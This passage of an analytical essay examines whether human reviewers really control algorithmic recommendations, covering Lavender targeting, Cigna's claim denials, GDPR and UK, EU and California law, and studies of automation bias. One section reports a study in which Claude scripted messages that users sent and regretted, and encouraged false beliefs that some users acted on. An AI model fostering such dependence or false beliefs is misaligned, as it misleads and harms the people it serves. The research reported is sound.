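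The same officer reviewed dozens of targets a day, which would take well under an hour at 20 seconds each. The reported procedure and the demand for targets are therefore more likely explanations for the speed than a shortage of hours in the working day. An intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets. The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence office called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

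On the officers' account, this review would fail the tracking condition because the decision changed with the target's sex but not with the strength of the evidence that he was a militant. Ynetnews also reports that the army approved extensive use of Lavender after random sampling suggested it was 90% accurate. If that means nine in ten of the people it marked were militants, every 10,000 names would include about 1,000 mistakes, and checking that the target was male would catch only the mistakes involving women.

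The IDF denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under its directives, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. IDF procedures also require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage.

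Both accounts could be partly true, because the reply describes the rules and the officers described their own work. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the accounts partly compatible, and raises the question of whether anyone vetted the targets between the machine's identifying them and the strike. The defence think tank RUSI cautions in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully assess the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems.

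About two years into the war, Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the investigation, discussed Lavender again in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. He described it as a black box that rated people, and said the army treated anyone above an arbitrary threshold as a militant. For many months, he said, officers only had to check the target's sex and the expected number of civilian deaths. This account repeats his earlier reporting, so it does not independently confirm it.

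### When refusing has a price

A reviewer with enough time and information may still follow a bad recommendation if refusing it would harm her own position. An article republished by PNHP, a group of American physicians that campaigns for national health insurance, describes pressure of this kind at Cigna. In early 2022, the company's dashboards allotted four minutes to a prior authorisation (a request for approval before expensive treatment), two to five minutes to most drug requests, and four and a half minutes to decisions about hospital discharge. One doctor, whom Cigna threatened to dismiss, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the cases well in four minutes.

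Her case concerns working too slowly, so it is only indirect evidence about workers who depart from an algorithm's instructions. But a speed target can indirectly penalise those departures too. Suppose a reviewer takes ten seconds to accept a recommendation and ten minutes to write up a refusal, and her employer expects an average of one minute per case. To meet that target, the reviewer can refuse at most about one recommendation in twelve. If one in five is wrong, she will have to accept more than half of the wrong ones, even if she recognises every one immediately.

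Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. That could be true, but the doctors may still have had a reason to sign PxDx denials quickly, because the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how many they had handled. If opening a patient's file slows doctors down, measuring their speed encourages them to accept the answer the software has already prepared.

The delivery driver in the table faces a more direct penalty, because the app counts each departure from its route against him, even when his own route was better. An employer could instead investigate bad outcomes, including those where the driver followed the app. If it investigates only departures, following the app is safer for him even when he thinks it is probably wrong.

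### Rules set in advance

A very short review might still involve real control if the reviewer did the thinking beforehand. Suppose a doctor spends a month studying when vitamin D tests are useful and writes a rule about which ones to pay for. Like a plan in Bratman's sense, the rule settles the question, so she should not have to repeat that work for every claim and might need only a second to apply the rule.

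This is a good argument when the reviewer wrote the rule, or at least understood and adopted it. She also needs to recognise cases that the rule does not fit and find out how often the rule is wrong. A doctor who never sees the patient's file is unlikely to notice such cases.

At Cigna, the doctors who signed the denials had generally not written the rule. ProPublica reports that Alan Muney, a paediatrician turned executive, created the original list with his team. The company controlled the rule and changed it knowingly. In 2014, officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and then added it. But the insurance plans had promised a decision by a medical director, which is not the same as control by the company's executives. Cigna argues that its coverage policies rest on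 peer-reviewed research, which supports the quality of the rule but does not show that the signing doctors were in control.

Control through a rule is also easier to accept when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. A patient who wrongly loses $350 can appeal and get the money back. In the Lavender case, sampling and a threshold would have given commanders some control over the expected number of mistakes, but they would not have known which people had been wrongly identified, and nobody can reverse a death. The IDF maintains that analysts examine each target, so its defence does not rely on a rule set in advance.

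Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that principals should delegate decisions that matter little to them. But the model includes only the principal's and the agent's gains and losses, and here outsiders bear the consequences. A decision could matter little to both the principal and the agent but a great deal to a patient.

An insurer that wanted to defend one-second reviews could test them by adding to each batch a few claims that its rule clearly gets wrong and counting how many the doctors stop.

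## When the law says the human did not decide

The Cigna patients relied on a promise in a private insurance plan, but several legislatures have written similar questions into law. A person's rights, or a product's need for official approval, can therefore depend on what a human contributed to a decision. Formal control is enough under some of these laws, while under others even full authority to refuse may not be.

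### How a credit score became a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

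The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered how far this right extends in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. It sent a lender negative information about a woman, called OQ in the case, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

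The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. The CJEU found that it was, because the score met all three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
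2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court applied the second condition to the score, not the bank's refusal, so a careful review by a banker would not have changed the answer. The bankers' actions mattered only to the third condition, as evidence of the score's effect. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* also interprets the ruling as covering cases where bank staff took part but almost always followed the score. The judgment therefore does not show that the bankers had stopped thinking. They could have studied every application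 and still refused nearly everyone with a low score.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, OQ could not have demanded this information from SCHUFA. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but it generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

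### Is the score-maker answerable for the lender's choice?

SCHUFA did not refuse anyone a loan, but the ruling makes it answerable for what banks do with its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks used it. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank refuses almost everyone below a threshold, and only information when another bank weighs it against income and savings. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses its scores, but as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

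The remedies are also awkward to apply to SCHUFA. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employee at SCHUFA could correct OQ's score but not give her the loan.

On the other hand, SCHUFA sells its scores for use in lending and is the only party that can explain them. This is a good reason to require it to explain a score, but a weaker reason to prohibit it from calculating one unless an exception applies. The GDPR attaches both the duty to explain and the prohibition to the word "decision", so the Court could not easily impose the first without the second.

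The ruling covers scores that play a "determining role", but the Court gave no percentage. Its argument about the gap in protection also depended on three parties being involved. An organisation that builds its own system can explain both the recommendation and the final decision, so there is less reason to treat its recommendation as a separate decision. It could still breach Article 22 if its reviewers merely passed the recommendation on. In a 2019 summary of British and European guidance, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said reviewers should not "routinely" apply a recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

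EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal to reword Article 22 would stop it from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text dropped the change.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, and the new provisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The government can also make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

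The consequences are milder than in the EU. A British organisation may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, hears their side, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, the ICO proposes that a reviewer should:

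- assess the decision while it is still possible to affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement in a decision either, because it happens long before the system assesses a particular person.

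The ICO accepts the argument that a quick review can be adequate if someone did the thinking beforehand, but only for simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and software then applies the rule, the shop has made the decision. But software that evaluates a tenant's payment history and behaviour makes a new decision about that tenant. Cigna's description of PxDx as a program that matches codes would bring it closer to the payment-card example, because the program would be applying a rule rather than evaluating people.

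The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO engaged with described their automated recruitment tools as decision support, because managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. The evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. The ICO also found that human involvement can vary within a single process. In one case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO would treat the rejections of red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

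The same British Act sets a far weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. If an analyst has that opportunity but never uses it, the decision still does not count as entirely automated.

California's test is closer to the ICO's. It covers businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on this technology, which requires them to notify people, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

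A business avoids these duties if a human reviewer is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, "review and analyze" it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision (definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, 2025).

An earlier draft from the California Privacy Protection Agency set a much broader test, which included technology whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. That would have covered many lenders who consult a credit score, even if they also examined the rest of the application. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency explains that it narrowed the definition after public comments, to focus on riskier uses without human involvement and to simplify compliance. It also removed insurance and essential goods and services from the list of significant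 decisions.

### Rules for the software and rules for the decision-maker

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

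Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes certain harmful decisions about them based on a high-risk system's output. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a careful human review doesn't remove the right. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The EU has postponed much of this. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027. The list includes systems for credit scoring and assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. Article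 86 is in a different chapter from the design requirements but relies on the same list, so people may disagree about whether anyone can invoke Article 86 before the new date.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some programs that advise clinicians from American medical device regulation. One condition is that the developer intends the clinician to be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, and not to "rely primarily" on the recommendation. The exemption does not cover programs that analyse medical images.

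The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these programs in January 2026. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This makes independent review more important, because the clinician sees no alternatives on the screen. The test still concerns the software's intended use, so a program can qualify by displaying its evidence clearly, even if a particular doctor never reads it.

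California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The law covers reviews both before and after treatment.

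The table shows which facts about the human matter under each test.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Information | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as applied in SCHUFA | Not decisive | Not decisive | Not decisive | How strongly decisions follow the score |
| UK test, with the ICO's draft criteria | Must be able to change the outcome | Training in the system's logic and limits | Relevant data and factors | A real assessment of every case |
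| UK test for the intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| California's automated decision rules | Must be able to make or change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | The output and other relevant information | Must review and analyse both |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to disregard or reverse the output | Must be able to understand and interpret it | Design must support understanding | Concerns what oversight the design allows |
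| AI Act, Article 86 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Whether the decision rests on the output |
| FDA independent-review condition | Assumed | Assumes a health professional | Basis of the recommendation | Intended use, not each doctor's conduct |
| California SB 1120 | Only the clinician may decide | Licence and relevant clinical competence | Patient's history and circumstances | Must consider the individual case |

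### An officer who agrees 98% of the time

Suppose an officer at a public agency decides claims for housing benefit, and a system recommends approving or refusing each one. Out of 1,000 claims, the system recommends 900 approvals and 100 refusals. The officer departs from 20 of these recommendations, so she follows the system in 98% of cases.

If she turned 20 proposed refusals into approvals, she followed 80% of the proposed refusals. If she instead turned 20 proposed approvals into refusals, she followed all of the proposed refusals. Her overall agreement rate is 98% either way, but only the second pattern resembles the finding in SCHUFA, which concerned what happened to people with low scores.

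In the EU, the second pattern would therefore support treating the recommendation as the decision, especially if an outside company supplied it. The agency could still operate lawfully if national law authorised the process and provided safeguards. With the first pattern, claimants would have a weaker SCHUFA argument, but they could still argue that the officer's review was a formality.

Under British law, the answer depends on how she handled each claim. If she read the files and understood the system, all 1,000 decisions could count as having meaningful human involvement, including the 980 where she agreed with it. If she read only the files of people the system recommended approving, the 100 decisions on proposed refusals could count as solely automated. The agency would then have to give those claimants the safeguards. If the claims involved health data, it would also have to meet the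 stricter conditions for automating the decisions.

California's privacy rules would not normally apply to her because they generally exclude government agencies, according to a fact sheet from the California Privacy Protection Agency. If she did similar work for a private landlord, the result would depend on whether she understood and analysed the output and could change the decision. Agreeing with the system 98% of the time would not by itself determine the result. Under the abandoned draft, the landlord's system would probably have been covered because its output was a key factor in the decision.

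The benefits system is on the AI Act's high-risk list whether the officer agrees with it in 98% of cases or in half. Once the postponed rules apply, its provider will have to make effective oversight possible. Claimants could seek an explanation under Article 86 even if the officer had examined every file thoroughly, as long as the decision rested on the system's output and met the article's other conditions.

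The two American medical rules don't cover housing benefit, but they would give opposite results for comparable medical work. A doctor who followed a diagnostic program in 98% of cases without reading its reasons would not, by that conduct alone, make the program a regulated device. An insurer's reviewer who followed software's denials in the same way would violate SB 1120 if he ignored the patients' histories. A reviewer without the necessary licence would violate it even if he read every history and overruled the software half the time.

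### Compliance on paper

An agency can document authority, competence and access to information without changing how anyone works. It can write the power to refuse into a job description, keep training certificates and add a link to the claimant's file. The ICO's recruitment case shows why such records are weak evidence. The manager had learned to review all the scores, so the training records would have looked satisfactory even though nobody examined the rejections of candidates rated red.

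The law can also encourage businesses to add a nominal human review. If human involvement exempts a business from providing notices and opt-outs, it has an incentive to have someone just click a button. The British rules reduce this incentive slightly, because an organisation can openly automate most decisions if it provides safeguards. Article 86 of the AI Act reduces it further, because the right to an explanation still applies when a human reviews the decision.

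A test based on actual practice is harder to satisfy with documents. For instance, to show that a low score does not determine the outcome, a bank would have to risk its own money by lending to some people with low scores.

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had made a genuine assessment. Both conditions are necessary, because reviewers who assess each case carefully will also often agree with an accurate system.

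Suppose the benefits system is right in 98% of cases. An officer who overrides 2% of its recommendations could have caught every mistake, or could have overridden only correct recommendations and doubled the number of wrong decisions. If the system is right in only 90% of cases, an officer with the same override rate leaves at least 8% of decisions wrong, even if every override was justified.

A regulator could therefore ask other officers to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's recommendations. Comparing their decisions with the original ones would give an estimate of how many mistakes the reviewers missed, although the second group could also be wrong. The regulator should request override rates for each officer, with approvals and refusals counted separately, since an agency's average could combine a few careful reviewers with many who never disagree with the system.

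Average review times can mislead in the same way. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of 900 approvals and ten minutes on each of 100 refusals averages 69 seconds per claim. So does an officer who spends 69 seconds on every claim, but only the first has given the refusals much attention. Logs of which documents each person opened before deciding would add useful detail, and would also identify the recruiter who never opened the red candidates' answers. They wouldn't show whether someone read a document after opening it.

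The ICO's 2019 advice also stressed that reviewers should be confident that they won't be penalized for overriding the system. A regulator could check this by obtaining performance targets and comparing the appraisals of officers who override often with those of officers who rarely do. The regulator should be more cautious about setting a target for overrides. If an agency had to show that its officers disagreed with 5% of recommendations, they could meet the target by reversing every twentieth one without reading the files.

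## Why people carry out wrong recommendations

An officer who has the authority, training, files and time to refuse a recommendation may still approve a wrong one. One common reason is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Aviation researchers described it first, and medical researchers later found it among clinicians who used decision-support software.

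Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* did, and errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The man with chest pain who stays at home on a chatbot's advice makes an error of commission, even though he does nothing, because he is following the advice. If he had asked only which antacid to buy, and had taken the lack of a warning about his heart as a good sign, he would have made an error of omission.

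The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of older automated systems, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, made errors of both omission and commission. Errors of commission are easier to study because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count the people who accept it, but some of those people would have made the same mistake without the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer.

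### What makes bad advice easy to accept

The simplest explanation is that checking takes effort. People consult an AI to avoid doing the whole task themselves, and a thorough check uses up some of the time they saved. A lawyer may need hours to find a useful precedent but only two minutes to confirm in a database that it exists. A doctor who wants to confirm a diagnosis, however, may have to take the history, study the scan and consider the alternatives, which is the work she hoped to avoid. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify.

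Skipping the check can be reasonable for the user. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and each mistake takes an hour to fix. A check that catches every mistake saves an average of three minutes per recommendation, so a five-minute check isn't worth the user's time. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the check saves an average of 36 seconds. This calculation leaves out anyone else the mistake affects, such as a patient, for whom the harm could be much worse than a lost hour.

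People who see a system get early cases right can keep trusting it on later ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to that early run.

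Chatbots may make the problem worse by wording wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. Some deference may also have little to do with whether the advice comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises work in which Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The label made no difference to the clinicians' accuracy.

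### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested whether physicians who had learned about the weaknesses of AI would still follow its mistakes. The trial, registered as *Trust or Verify?*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, conventional diagnostic resources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

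Three physicians who did not know which group each participant belonged to then graded the answers. The main score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
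|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points in the reasoning score implies a gap of about 23 points on the altered cases.

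The physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They could also reject a recommendation after reading it, and they had other sources and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. They came close to meeting all six conditions for effective control. The researchers assigned the errors at random, so the errors likely caused the lower scores. Being free to reject recommendations did not fully protect these physicians, even with training.

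The trial does not separate the harm of misleading advice from the loss of useful advice. A physician who spotted all three planted errors might still have scored lower than the control group, because she had to solve those cases without help while the control group had sound recommendations for them. A third group working without AI would have shown how much each effect contributed. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped even though it didn't prevent the drop.

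The study had 44 participants, enough to detect a large average effect but not to estimate it precisely or show much about which physicians are most vulnerable. Written cases also can't show how often patients would be harmed. A real patient may return with new symptoms, or a laboratory result may contradict the diagnosis, but a tired doctor in a busy clinic may also check less carefully than a volunteer who knows she is being studied. The error rate was artificial too, so 73.3% doesn't estimate how physicians perform with GPT-4o's own mistakes or with the stronger models available now.

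### Do warning lights help?

In a follow-up, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. Their *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who again had six written cases and could consult recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors for everyone. The control group saw the recommendations alone, and the other group saw two additions:

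- a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests;
- a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be anywhere from very small to substantial.

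This is encouraging evidence for warnings about particular cases, but it doesn't settle whether displayed uncertainty helps people reject bad advice. The reasoning score covers both sound and flawed recommendations, so green lights could have raised it by persuading physicians to accept good advice, even if red lights changed nothing. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. A general reminder that ChatGPT is accurate might even make someone less suspicious of a particular mistake.

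The traffic light was also closer to a second opinion than to a measure of ChatGPT's own uncertainty. Other models can probably catch a planted error fairly well, because they had no part in producing it. They may be worse at catching a natural mistake that several models share. In that case, the light could be green and give the physician more reason to trust a wrong answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to agreement between two assessments when that agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether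 or not the two assessments agreed.

Participants who saw the separate assessments accepted more of the correct advice than those who did not (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but they also rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Agreement between the assessments made people more likely to follow the advice, while visible disagreement did not change their decisions.

A confidence display can therefore help only if it usually shows red when the advice is wrong and people act on that warning. The physicians' higher scores make it plausible that a reliable signal can work. But the legal duty Yao proposes, to provide epistemic metadata, would not ensure that the signal is reliable or that users pay attention to it.

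### Explanations and citations

Reasons might help more than colours, because a user can check them for flaws. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without a language model. The other three groups saw GPT-4's output in different formats, with any mistakes left in.

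| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with the control group | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points higher, not statistically significant | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points higher, not statistically significant | 63.3% to 80.0% for the first diagnosis |
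| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points higher | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

Their results support this conclusion when the alternative is a list of five diagnoses, but hardly when it is a single diagnosis with little explanation, because radiologists in the single-diagnosis and step-by-step groups followed wrong advice about equally often. The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. Its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but not when they kept only cases where the output was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. GPT-4 also gave few wrong answers, only four of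 the 20 in the step-by-step format.

The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete to radiologists, so they stop looking for a sixth.

Citations seem to make an answer easier to check, because the reader can compare it with its source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians and a dermatology assistant called CORA. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

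Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because the physicians had committed to an answer first, the study also allows the stricter measure of commission errors. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one passage did.

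Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that shows the answer is correct. A physician who sees such a passage may feel she has checked the answer when she has only confirmed that the passage is on the right topic. But the figures come from very few decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

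Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task, according to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, anyone can verify a completed sudoku in a minute, but a used-car price is harder to verify. This may explain why results on explanations differ. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but had no detectable effect on whether people rejected wrong advice.

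### Members of the public and medical chatbots

People without medical training have fewer ways to check a diagnosis, but the largest experiment described here found a more complicated problem than their following a chatbot too readily. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. They asked participants to name the conditions they had considered and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

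The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. Doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and a separate group of doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named a relevant condition more often.

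Some of the loss occurred before the AI gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user added more symptoms later. Patients are more likely to leave out important symptoms because they may not know which ones matter, whereas a doctor would know which questions to ask.

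The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the models' suggestions. Participants accepted some wrong suggestions and discarded some correct ones, with little ability to tell them apart.

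Chatbots could also give very different advice in response to similar questions. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known what the other was told. When the researchers asked for reasons, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

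Bean and colleagues collected the conversations between August and October 2024, and newer models may produce better questions and more consistent advice. The participants were also acting out a scenario, without the pain or fear that might make a real patient more careful or more easily swayed. Even so, the experiment shows that a model's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well people will do when they use it.

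### Messages sent word for word

Outside experiments, people also ask chatbots about matters with no agreed right answer, such as what to write to a former partner. A recommendation can then be wrong because it leads the person to act against their own values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

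In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change and then came back for the next one. In this example of Type 2 planning, users could still decide not to send a message, but they had handed over the wording, timing and strategy to Claude.

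Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations and found signs in about 270 of them (0.018%) that users had acted against their values. Typically, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say they regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have followed their intuition.

The researchers regard this rate as a lower bound, because many people who regret a message never return to tell the chatbot. Other people may never regret theirs. In a further 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users still held the beliefs, so a search for regret would have missed them.

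Regret doesn't always show that a plan was wrong either, since a person may regret a sensible message that got a painful reply. The researchers could not see what happened outside the conversation, and another version of Claude classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so they could still differ considerably. The study is better evidence that people carry out such plans than of how often they do.

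Saving effort explains some of this behaviour, but many users asked for a decision or a script. In a separate set of conversations, users gave higher than average approval to those with a moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. A user who likes the advice at the time has little reason to look for a flaw in it. Signs of actual harm were also more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or had become emotionally attached to it.

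### Rejecting good advice

People also reject correct recommendations. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even after learning it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right.

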